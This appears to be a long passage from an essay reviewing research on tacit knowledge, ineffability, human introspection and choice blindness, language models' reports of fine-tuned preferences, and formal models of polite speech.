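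A harder problem is that a trained model can use clues unrelated to quality, such as a post's length or date. Spangher and colleagues statistically removed every such clue they had identified from the trained model's predictions. Its score on the Reddit stories fell from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above the estimated limit of 0.668 for written criteria. But the trained model stayed ahead of the written criteria in only three of the 13 tasks they examined, and in one of those by just 0.005. They argue that the correction is too severe because it also removes real quality. For example, a longer story may be better partly because it is longer. That seems right, but it leaves the other ten tasks inconclusive.

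Two annotators looked for what the texts with the largest gaps had in common, and most often mentioned clear writing, a twist and novelty. These qualities are easy to name, but it is hard to say what makes a text clear or novel in terms that a judge could apply. Novelty also depends on what else people have written, which the trained model could partly learn from thousands of examples.

Spangher and colleagues say they ruled out other explanations for the gap but did not show that it is tacit knowledge as a person holds it. They also say they did not separate bodily knowledge from collective knowledge. No expert wrote criteria for the study, and an experienced editor might supply one that the automated searches missed. Part of the gap would then be knowledge that nobody had written down yet.

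### What choices reveal that criteria leave out

The trained model was given texts and verdicts without the judges' reasons, yet it predicted many verdicts that the written criteria got wrong. Some of what the criteria omitted could therefore be recovered from the judges' choices. When the model and the criteria disagreed about which paper in a group had the most citations, the model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria. For votes on stories, it was right 1.5 times as often. The model chose the humans' favourite more often than the criteria did in 13 of 16 such tasks.

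An editor who can't say what she is looking for can teach an assistant the same way, by showing him what she accepts and rejects. After a few hundred manuscripts he may be able to guess her decisions, but he won't necessarily know her actual reasons, because different priorities can lead to the same choices. The trained model has the same limitation, and most of its examples came from groups. The researchers would need individual ratings to separate a shared preference from differences between people, and they had those only for peer review.

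The researchers also tested selecting texts by written criteria alone. For each prompt, they used 18 responses written by language models and added real human ones. The text the trained model ranked first came, on average, at about the 70th percentile of the ranking by criteria, while the text ranked first by the criteria reached only about the 60th percentile of the trained model's ranking. For one prompt about a necromancer, the top text by the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, while the trained model's top text was a first-person account with no dialogue and a distinctive voice.

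Spangher and colleagues conclude that selecting for written criteria loses preferences that nobody has written down. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. The result is suggestive, but no human judged the generated texts, and the researchers only picked among finished texts rather than training a model to satisfy the criteria. The direction of the difference is also unsurprising, because the trained model could use the criteria, but selection by the criteria could not draw on the model.

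### Describing a face and then recognising it

These studies concern judgments about texts, which are already in words. Sensory experience starts further from language, and trying to describe it can interfere with memory. In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a simulated bank robbery. Those who then described the robber were 25% worse at identifying him in a line-up than those who instead listed US states and their capitals. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing.

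Later studies suggested that the effect might be much smaller, so 31 laboratories repeated the experiment. Zwaan (2014), who ran one of the laboratories, explains in *verbal overshadowing what can we learn* that an error in the instructions put two tasks in the wrong order, so the first set of replications matched the original study's fourth experiment instead of its first. According to the *Registered Replication Report* (2014), people in this set who described the robber straight after the video were 4% less likely than the others to pick him out. In a second set, people who described him 20 minutes after the video were 16% less likely to do so. The effect is real but smaller than in the original experiment, and the mistake helped reveal that it is very sensitive to timing.

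*Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise* sets out two explanations for why describing something can make people worse at recognising it. The description may create a second, less accurate memory that competes with the visual one. Alternatively, describing a face may shift attention to its separate features when people would recognise it better as a whole. On either account, the risk is greatest for people whose perceptual skill exceeds their ability to describe what they see. *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* reproduces the effect in a computer model that includes no such shift of attention. It also shows that a single line-up is a noisy test, which may be why some earlier replications failed.

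The experiments measured recognition, not how much of a face a description leaves out. They still give a reason to be careful with someone who has already told her story, because the words she first used for an experience may have affected what she remembers of it.

### Ineffability as lost information

Philosophers call an experience ineffable if words can't fully convey it. Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Sources of richness and ineffability for phenomenally conscious states*, treat ineffability as a matter of degree. They define the richness of an experience X as its entropy, H(X), and its ineffability as the conditional entropy H(X|Y), where Y is a description of the experience. Cheng and Cotterell apply the same measure to a speaker's meaning.

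On one account, much of the information in an experience is lost before the person tries to speak. Brain activity tends to settle into stable patterns, called attractors, and many slightly different starting points lead to the same pattern. Two experiences of red could therefore differ when they occur but end up as the same pattern in working memory. The word "red" identifies that pattern but doesn't describe it. More information is lost when the speaker chooses her words, and again when the listener tries to imagine what she felt.

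Ji and colleagues argue that conditional entropy is a poor measure of how well a listener grasps a speaker's experience. Suppose that whenever Alice thinks and talks about tennis, Bob thinks about Beethoven. The conditional entropy is low, because anyone who knew this pattern could work out Alice's thoughts from Bob's, even though his thoughts are nothing like hers. For communication between people, they prefer conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that could reconstruct Alice's experience from Bob's. They prove a link between this measure and how differently two people's minds work. The more their minds differ, the more ineffable each person's experience is to the other.

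How much of an experience is lost when we put it into words depends on how much we experienced, and philosophers disagree about that. Some think that we experience far more than working memory can hold, and others think that we only seem to. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) contrasts the tens of megabits per second that pass through the optic nerve with a limit of a few hundred bits per second on what people can consciously report. The difference doesn't settle the dispute, because a signal in the optic nerve is not yet an experience, and much of it is repetitive.

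How much is lost in putting an experience into words also varies between languages. Trott, in *Language models and the ineffable*, notes that English speakers agree much less on words for smells than on words for what they see, whereas the Jahai, a hunter-gatherer people, name smells as consistently as sights. So at least some of English speakers' difficulty in naming smells comes from English. Pain may be harder to describe. A patient who calls her pain "throbbing" gives a doctor little information, but the McGill Pain Questionnaire groups that word with others like "pulsing" and "beating", and together they indicate a pain that comes and goes in a rhythm, which is useful in diagnosis even though the doctor does not feel the pain.

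### What text preserves of colour and sound

Text nevertheless contains a surprising amount of information about how experiences relate to one another. Psychologists study these relations by asking people to rate how similar pairs of colours or sounds are, then placing similar ones close together. Colours arranged this way form a wheel, while musical notes form a helix, because a note resembles both its neighbours and the notes an octave above and below it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that both shapes also appear in the ratings of language models trained largely on text.

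The ratings come from *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), which asked several GPT models to rate each pair ten times and compared the averages with human ratings.

| Kind of stimulus | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 0.89 |
| Colour | 0.89 |
| Consonants | 0.57 |
| Taste | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 0.42 |

These results are for models from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, but its lead over the other models was not especially large for colours, which suggests that the images were not the main reason for its success.

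The models did worst on timbre, the quality that makes a clarinet sound different from a violin. Pitch, loudness and colour have compact notations, such as note names, decibels and colour codes, and a model may be able to estimate similarity from the notation alone. Taste and timbre have no such notation, and people describe them with comparisons and loose adjectives. That may explain part of the difference in performance, though the correlations can't show how much.

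Trott identifies a limit of all such tests. To find out what a text-only model has learned about an experience, a researcher has to ask in words, and the model has to answer in words. If some aspect of the experience can't be put into words, no such question can test for it. A high score is therefore evidence only about the part of the experience that can be put into words.

### Relations between experiences and what they are like

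A model can represent how colours relate to one another without being able to identify which colour someone saw. It may place crimson close to scarlet and far from green, yet fail to identify from the words "darkish red" which chip a speaker saw, as the models in Cheng and Cotterell's colour game often did.

We may also know how a person's colour experiences relate to one another without knowing what a colour looks like to them. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019) calls some relations between experiences, such as differences in intensity, "collatable", meaning that people can compare them with one another. Two people can agree that one red is more intense than another without being able to check whether red looks the same to both of them.

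Philosophers illustrate this by imagining a woman who describes colours as everyone else does but experiences two of them differently. When she looks at a lemon, she has the experience others have of blue, and when she looks at the sky, she has their experience of yellow. Her experiences of red and green are the same as theirs. If red, yellow, green and blue are placed in that order at equal distances around a wheel, swapping yellow and blue leaves the distance between every pair of colours unchanged, so she gives the same similarity ratings as other people. She also calls lemons yellow, because that is the word she learned for their colour.

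Such a swap may not be possible with real colours. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so exchanging them would change how each compares with white, and her ratings might reveal the swap. The more irregular the relations between colours are, the fewer swaps would go unnoticed, and the more we could learn from a complete set of similarity ratings. Fleming and Shea (2024) examine the hypothesis that experienced similarity is part of what an experience is like. If the hypothesis is right, someone who learns that a certain red looks closer to orange than to purple has learned something about the experience of seeing it, even if he has never seen a colour.

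## Whether speakers know their own reasons and priorities

Even an articulate reviewer can report only the reasons she is aware of. If she doesn't realise that she criticised a novel mildly because she will soon share a stage with its author, her sincere explanation will mislead anyone who relies on it. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how well people know what influences them.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

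The sceptical view comes mainly from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), in which Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. On their account, people explain their own behaviour much as an outsider would, by working out what would plausibly cause someone to act that way, so their explanations are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and wrong otherwise.

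They found their best-known result partly by accident, while trying to influence shoppers with the smell of garments. They asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and when asked directly whether it could have made a difference, virtually everyone denied it.

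In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent. The word pairs doubled the frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. Students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Some of them may have been right, since about half of the students who gave a prompted answer would have given it anyway. The stocking experiment has the same weakness, because it shows that position affected some people's choices but does not show whose.

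A third experiment better supports the idea that people rely on general beliefs about causes. It used a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some of the 152 students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out had no detectable effect on how moving they found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost exactly the same effect. Both groups were wrong in the same way, as we would expect if they were consulting the same beliefs about what makes a scene moving.

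Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged the limits of these studies. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They accepted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also said the experiments showed only that people could not reliably identify these influences seconds or minutes later, not that people are never accurate.

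Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, questioned whether position caused the choices. Shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right, comparing each pair with the ones before it. The comparison would then have caused the choice, and position would only have been correlated with it. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that shoppers tend to hold off on choosing the first things they see in favour of later ones. So a shopper who said that the last pair seemed a little better than the one before might have described her decision accurately, even though the pairs were identical. An interviewer interested in position would have counted her as unaware of her reason.

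*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with the causes of that process, and that introspection should be judged only on how well it captures the process. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help explain why so many people chose the stockings on the right, because a shopper could observe her own deliberation perfectly and still not know the real reason for her choice.

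Newell and Shanks concluded that psychologists had exaggerated the role of unconscious influences in decision-making. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed that the evidence for these influences is only as good as the tests of what people are aware of, but thought Newell and Shanks understated how much evidence there is. They also argued that, because of how the mind is organised, some information probably affects what people do without their being able to report it.

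### Explaining a choice one did not make

The stocking experiment could not identify any individual whose explanation was wrong. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to identify such people. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the other photograph instead.

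After excluding two people who saw through the trick, the researchers had 354 swapped trials. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of them, or 13%. Adding every swap they identified in interviews afterwards raised the figure to no more than 26%. Participants were no better at detecting swaps when the two faces looked less alike. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% said they would notice if someone tried such a swap.

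The researchers called this choice blindness. Participants must have invented some of their explanations, because these mentioned features that only the rejected woman had. For example, a participant who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Other explanations must have reflected the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled.

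People's explanations after a swap were similar to their explanations of real choices, which is the most important result for anyone trying to infer reasons from words. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found no difference between the two groups in certainty, detail or emotion, and the explanations were about the same length. The only clear difference was that people questioned their own motives more often after a swap, though in just 5% of those cases. A reader of the transcripts would have had little chance of telling which explanations followed a swap.

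The effect also occurs with taste and smell. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, asked people to choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched them before people tasted or smelled them again. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

Participants may have noticed a swap without mentioning it. Johansson and colleagues counted detections generously in the interviews, but they accepted that asking people directly on each trial would probably have revealed more. They were sure that most people would spot the swaps if told to look for them. The experiment therefore shows what people notice when they have no reason to be suspicious.

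A second objection is that the invented explanations may not be typical of ordinary ones. Someone who trusts the experimenter may look at the photograph in her hand, see something she likes, and mention it. This shows that she can give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with her choice, but not that she does so when nobody has switched the photograph. Johansson and colleagues mention the more radical possibility that people normally invent their reasons, but the experiment can't settle it, because the researchers had no independent evidence of why anyone chose a particular face. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented the method as a way to continue the research Nisbett and Wilson began.

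### Estimating priorities from choices

To check whether someone has described her priorities correctly, a researcher needs evidence other than her own account, such as the choices she makes.

Suppose a woman is choosing between two flats that differ only in monthly rent and commuting time. She says she would pay 15 euros more a month for each minute cut from her commute. Flat A costs 900 euros and is 40 minutes from work, while Flat B costs 1,000 euros and is 30 minutes away. By her stated figure, the ten minutes saved are worth 150 euros a month to her, more than the extra 100 euros in rent, so she should take B, but she takes A.

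One choice is weak evidence, since she may have been careless. A researcher would therefore offer her many pairs of flats, varying the rent and the commute separately so that their effects can be told apart, and fit a logistic regression to her choices:

log-odds of choosing A = w₁ × (rent of B − rent of A) + w₂ × (commute of B − commute of A)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that she chooses A to the probability that she chooses B. The regression finds the weights w₁ and w₂ that best fit all her choices. If they are 0.02 per euro and 0.10 per minute, one minute counts as much as five euros, because 0.10 / 0.02 = 5.

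For the two flats above, these weights give log-odds of 0.02 × 100 − 0.10 × 10 = 1, which means a 73% chance that she chooses A. If a minute really counted for 15 euros, w₂ would be 0.30, the log-odds would be −1 and the chance would be only 27%. Over a hundred similar choices, the two sets of weights lead to very different totals, so her choices can show that five euros is much closer to the truth than 15.

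She may have overestimated how much she cares about her time, or she may have been thinking of a real commute on a crowded train instead of a number in a table. The estimate also assumes that she weighs advantages against disadvantages. If she instead follows a rule, such as taking the cheaper flat whenever it saves at least 80 euros, the regression will still produce a value for a minute, although she never used one. Different values can also lead to the same choices, so the five euros don't show why her time matters to her.

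When options have more than two attributes, researchers usually calculate the correlation between the reported weights and the estimated ones. A correlation of 1 means the two sets rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The measure ignores scale, so a person whose reported weights were all double the estimated ones would still score 1.

### People who described their priorities accurately

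*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies that used this method with 1,144 people in the United States. In three of the studies, each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described both options on nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The homes were hypothetical, but people who chose between films later had to watch the trailer for one of their choices. After making their choices, participants reported how much each attribute had mattered to them and how they had combined the attributes.

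Morris and colleagues allowed for people choosing in different ways. Some people weigh up all the attributes, but others base their choice on a single attribute, treat every attribute they care about as equally important, or note only which option is better on each attribute and not by how much. Only 40% of the participants used none of these shortcuts. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did the full weighing. Morris and colleagues argue that those studies probably misrepresented how much people knew, because they compared people's reports with the wrong model of how they chose.

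The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. With those people excluded, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about their shortcuts. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported whether they had used each of the three shortcuts, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

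These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their mean prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted at least 0.80. Senior faculty were the furthest off, with a mean of 0.32.

The participants might have worked out their priorities from their own choices, or from general knowledge of what people want in a home. The last two studies tested this with observers. Each observer saw all the choices one earlier participant had made, tried to report that person's weights, and earned a bonus for accuracy. The earlier participants had received no such bonus, yet their correlations were higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32.

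Self-reports therefore deserve more trust than the older experiments suggest, at least about choices like these. The conditions favoured accuracy. A table set out the attributes, participants were told at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and they had little reason to hide a preference for large kitchens. Nisbett and Wilson would have expected accurate reports here, because all the influences were noticeable and plausible. But they would have attributed the accuracy to beliefs that outsiders share, which does not easily explain why the observers did worse with the same general beliefs and the full record of choices.

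The comparison also gives reason for caution about observers' judgments, since the person who made the choices evidently had some source of knowledge that observers lacked. Morris and colleagues think it was probably introspection. They can't rule out alternatives such as memories of earlier choices between real homes, although people with more experience of renting or of films were no more accurate. Observers who were demographically similar to the person they were judging did no better than other observers.

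The choices did contain enough information to estimate the person's priorities, though. The researchers estimated the weights from the same 100 choices that the observers saw, and anyone with a computer and the right model could have done the same. The observers could not work out the weights in their heads. In everyday life, a reader rarely has a hundred carefully varied choices to analyse, so someone who doubts a reviewer's account of what she values in novels may have no better evidence than that account.

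Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues looked for traits that predicted accuracy, including how insightful people considered themselves, and found none. A speaker's belief that she understands herself is therefore little help in deciding whether to rely on her account.

### Language models with random preferences

A language model can also make many choices and then report its priorities. But a model trained on human writing has learned what people usually want. It can report that a flat buyer values quiet and low prices, and often be right, without any access to what drives its own choices. An accurate report therefore doesn't show that the model has such access.

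Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. They tested two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth choosing a flat and Thor choosing a refrigerator, and gave each one five random weights between −100 and 100. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 50 example choices for each character. The examples never included the weights.

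The weights were random, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and common sense couldn't be used to predict his preferences. The researchers also asked for choices and reports in separate conversations, so a model couldn't infer the weights by looking back at its choices.

The models learned the preferences well. The weights estimated from their new choices correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the random weights the researchers had assigned. The table shows the correlations between the weights the models reported and those estimated from their choices.

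| Source of the reported weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing the random weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native weights, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native weights, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models, which had never seen the example choices, were almost useless at guessing the random weights. The models trained on choices must therefore have learned something about their new preferences that they could report. Training them to report the correct weights for half of the characters then made their reports about the other half more accurate.

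The last two rows concern native weights, the ones a model already uses for characters that were not part of its training, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. Training on reports about the random weights helped here as well, which suggests that the benefit extends beyond preferences that researchers instilled. This evidence is weaker, because native preferences largely follow common sense and a model could describe them correctly by guessing. Training on random weights can't have improved the model's common sense, but it may have taught the model how to use the scale. For example, a model might answer 80 for price because price matters a lot, when a preference for low prices should be −80. Learning to use the minus sign would by itself make its answers much more accurate.

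Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models' accuracy to the figure of about 0.80 for people. The comparison is loose because the models reported five weights where people reported nine, the models' correlation was calculated across all the characters together, and one of the studies of people found 0.86. Plunkett and colleagues also don't claim to have shown introspection. Learning to choose as Macbeth would may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's preferences, without any examination of how they were choosing. And the experiment tests whether a model can report a factor when asked, whereas experiments with planted hints test whether it mentions a factor unprompted in its written reasoning.

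### Accurate reports and their causes

A self-report can be accurate without coming from the process it describes. A reviewer might think critics are supposed to care most about plot, and say for that reason that she does. Her report could still be true. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) call a self-report grounded if the process it describes caused it, and reserve "introspection" for reports that are both accurate and grounded. They looked for signs of grounding inside language models.

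They repeated the random-weights experiment with Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, which are open models whose internal workings researchers can examine. All five learned to make the right choices, but only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately. In a separately tuned version of that model, the ability to report developed late. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the assigned weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it to report anything.

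The pattern did not always hold. Of two Gemma-4 models, only the larger, with 31 billion parameters, produced strong reports, and these did not lag behind its choices. The tuned Qwen3 model also did much better early in training when it could reason in writing before answering, though the researchers checked this in only one run. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models ended up with reports negatively correlated with their choices, which the researchers can't fully explain.

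A language model processes text in a sequence of layers. When Atkinson and colleagues disabled the newly trained parts layer by layer, they found that the accurate version of the largest Qwen3 model stored its preferences five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate version. They suspect that early storage lets the model's existing machinery for producing descriptions use the preferences. A further experiment supports this. The 14-billion-parameter model couldn't report its preferences accurately when they trained all 40 layers, but did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

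They then tested directly whether choices and reports had a common cause. They built 32 pairs of models, one in each pair starting from the accurate version and the other from the inaccurate version. Both learned the same new character's preferences from the same examples, and both made good choices. For each model, they estimated how much every newly trained part contributed to its choices and to its reports, and compared the two patterns. On a measure where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

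As a check, the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. This is good evidence that these models' choices and reports drew on some of the same stored information.

The measure can separate two groups of models, but their scores overlap, so it is unreliable for a single model. The researchers point out that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right without depending on the process behind its choices. Its reports could match an introspecting model's word for word, so readers could not tell the two apart from the reports alone. The experiments also used simple preferences with five weights, and small sets of added parameters instead of fully retrained models. They leave open whether the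 measure would work for a preference nobody had planted.

### Whether there is a settled fact to report

All of these experiments assume that a person or model has definite reasons and priorities, which it may or may not be able to report. Choice blindness gives some reason to doubt this assumption. Someone may fail to notice that she is holding the wrong photograph because she never had a precise reason for choosing the other one. Johansson and colleagues accept that people can form detailed intentions, but think we should not assume they do so in everyday decisions. Several philosophers have raised more general doubts, which would affect the thesis in different ways.

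In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines that everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle", and that nobody can look into anyone else's box. People could use the word successfully even if their boxes held different things, or nothing at all, so the contents can't give the word its meaning. If words for sensations work the same way, a reader can fully understand "my tooth aches" without knowing what the ache is like for the speaker. The thesis would still be true of experiences, but the reader's ignorance would no longer count as a failure to understand the words. Wittgenstein was disputing a theory of how such words get their meaning, and he did not deny that people have sensations. His argument also hardly applies to priorities, because they have effects that others can observe; for example, a woman who values a minute at five euros will end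 up in different flats from one who values it at 15.

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist could translate it as "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and by adjusting his translations of other words he could make either fit everything that speakers of the language would ever say or do. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. If he was right, a reader who seems uncertain between two meanings may have nothing left to learn, because both describe the same state. The reader should then count them as one when calculating the conditional entropy, but only if they imply the same behaviour in every possible situation. In most cases that trouble readers, the rival interpretations imply different behaviour. For example, a reviewer who thought a novel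 decent might lend it to a friend, while one who thought it dull would not.

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett held versions of interpretivism, the view that what makes it true that someone has a belief or desire is, roughly, that attributing it to her best makes sense of her behaviour as a whole. Davidson thought an interpreter who knew enough about a speaker's behaviour and circumstances, and assumed she was largely rational, could work out what she believed and meant. Dennett, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), treated attributing beliefs and desires as a way to predict what someone will do. When two attributions predict a person's behaviour equally well, there may be no further fact that makes one of them right.

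If interpretivism is correct, no judgment is hidden from every possible observer, and a state is private only in the sense that the reader lacks evidence of it. The thesis still holds, because it concerns a reader who has only the words and their context, and Davidson's interpreter would use much more. But some questions about motive may then have no answer. If a reviewer has reason to be both kind and cautious, and everything she does fits both motives, Dennett could say that neither is the real one. Davidson's causal account of action counts against this conclusion, because it implies that there is a fact about whether the driver raised his arm in order to signal.

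In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the psychologist Nick Chater makes the more radical claim that people improvise their decisions, guided by what they remember saying and doing before, rather than consulting a store of beliefs and preferences. If he is right, Grice's philosopher, whose explanation of an old passage is more like a decision than a memory, would be the normal case. The thesis would then have to specify a time. A verdict the reviewer improvised as she wrote could still have produced her words, and a different verdict could have produced the same ones. But the explanation she gives her editor a month later may be a new improvisation, and so poor evidence of the original verdict.

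The studies of homes and films answer part of this challenge. People's choices were consistent enough for the researchers to estimate their weights, and their later reports usually agreed with those estimates, so any weights they had improvised lasted at least until the end of the session. The results don't show that the weights existed before the session. A participant might have decided to favour kitchens during the first few choices and continued to do so, as Chater would expect.

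The language models with random preferences are a clearer case. The researchers had chosen the weights, and the models' choices showed that training had instilled them, so there was a fact for the models to report correctly or incorrectly, regardless of what they said. A reviewer who half liked a novel, however, may have no opinion on whether it deserves three stars or four until an editor asks her for a rating. If so, a reader who can't find the answer in her review has not overlooked anything.

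## What speakers choose to leave out

A reviewer who knows exactly what she thinks of a novel may still leave some of it out of her review, to spare the author's feelings or help a publisher sell the book. Readers can sometimes work out what she left out. How much they can infer depends on how well they know her motives, what she could have said instead, and whether anyone could have checked it.

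### Guessing an opinion and a motive together

Someone who asks a friend what she thought of his work has to work out from her answer both how good she thinks it is and how hard she is trying to be nice. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) presents a mathematical model of this situation. In its example, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how it was. Her private opinion is a rating from zero to three hearts. Her eight possible replies combine "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing".

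To choose one, Ann imagines a listener who takes words literally. She gives each answer w a score that depends on her real rating s:

score of w = φ × ln P(s | w) + (1 − φ) × (average hearts that w suggests) − cost of w

P(s | w) is the probability that the literal listener would assign to her real rating after hearing w, so the first part of the score rewards accuracy. The second part rewards answers that please Bob by suggesting a high rating. The number φ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on accuracy as opposed to kindness. Longer answers, such as those with "wasn't", score lower because of their length. The higher an answer's score, the more likely she is to give it.

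Bob knows neither s nor φ. He considers every combination of the two and asks how likely Ann would then have been to say what she said:

P(s, φ | w) ∝ P(w | s, φ) × P(s) × P(φ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the last two terms are Bob's priors about the poem and about Ann. If Ann says "amazing", the poem may deserve three hearts, or she may only want to please Bob, in which case he has learned little about the poem. "Terrible" is much easier to interpret, because a speaker who wanted to please him would not say it. "Not bad" could be an accurate description of a two-heart poem or a kind way to describe a worse one.

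Yoon and colleagues then gave Ann a further motive, which they call self-presentation. She can anticipate Bob's reasoning and choose her words partly to influence what he concludes about her. A speaker who wants to seem kind overpraises. A speaker who wants to seem honest is harsher than one who only wants to inform, because kindness could not explain a harsh remark. A speaker who wants to seem both kind and honest prefers answers like "not terrible".

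Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 people in the United States, who each read 12 short scenarios. Each scenario gave Ann's rating and her goal, which was to be informative, to make Bob feel good, or both. Participants then chose what she would say. The results confirmed the main preregistered prediction that when Ann had both goals, people would use more negation the worse the work was.

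The full model explained 97% of the variation in people's choices, but a version without the kindness goal explained 96%, so this measure hardly separates them. A comparison that penalises models for excess flexibility favoured the full model over the next best by a factor of at least 50,000. Only the full model reproduced people's strong preference for "not terrible" and "not bad" when Ann had both goals and the poem deserved no hearts.

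This is good evidence about how people think polite speakers choose their words, but weaker evidence about how listeners interpret them, because participants only chose what Ann would say. An earlier paper from the same group, *Talking with tact*, did compare a simpler model with people's inferences about a polite speaker. The researchers never mentioned self-presentation to participants. They estimated from participants' choices that it outweighed the other two motives under every goal, and that estimate depends on the model being right.

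Some polite phrases may also be habits. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* treats politeness as a mixture of strategy and convention. If everyone in Ann's circle says "not bad" about amateur poetry, Bob learns less about her motives from the phrase than the model implies.

Participants also had to judge the whole poem, whereas a real speaker could praise just one metaphor in the second stanza, an option Yoon and colleagues mention. Bob would then have to decide what Ann's silence about the other stanzas meant.

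### A critic who praises everything

We can work through a simpler version of Bob's problem by hand. Suppose critics like half the books they review. Half of all critics are honest and write "good" only about books they liked. The other half are kind and write "good" about every book. A reader who comes across an unfamiliar critic doesn't know whether the critic is honest or kind.

Before reading a critic's review, a reader considers four cases equally likely: she is honest and liked the book, honest and disliked it, kind and liked it, or kind and disliked it. If she calls the book "good", he can rule out only the case where she is honest and disliked it, since a kind critic would praise it either way. She liked the book in two of the three remaining cases, so the chance that she liked it rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

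Now suppose he reads two more of her reviews, of different books, and both say "good". An honest critic would write three "goods" in a row only if she liked all three books, which happens one time in eight. A kind critic would always do so. The odds that she is kind are therefore eight to one, a probability of 8/9. If she is kind, the chance that she liked any given book is still 1/2, and if she is honest, she certainly liked it. Combining the two gives

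8/9 × 1/2 + 1/9 × 1 = 5/9

| Reviews read, all "good" | Chance that she is kind | Chance that she liked a given book |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 3/5 |
| 3 | 8/9 | 5/9 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 50.05% |

After reading ten reviews by the same critic, a reader can be almost sure that she praises every book. Reading more of her work has told him a good deal about her motive, but it has made her opinion of each book so much harder to infer that he knows practically nothing about what she liked.

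On average, however, extra text can't increase a reader's uncertainty. If any of the three reviews says "bad", the reader can infer that the reviewer is honest, and so knows her opinion of all three books. Averaged over all outcomes, the reader's uncertainty about the first book falls from 0.69 bits after one review to 0.56 after three. It rises, from 0.92 bits to 0.99, only for readers who see only "good" reviews, but they are more than half of all readers.

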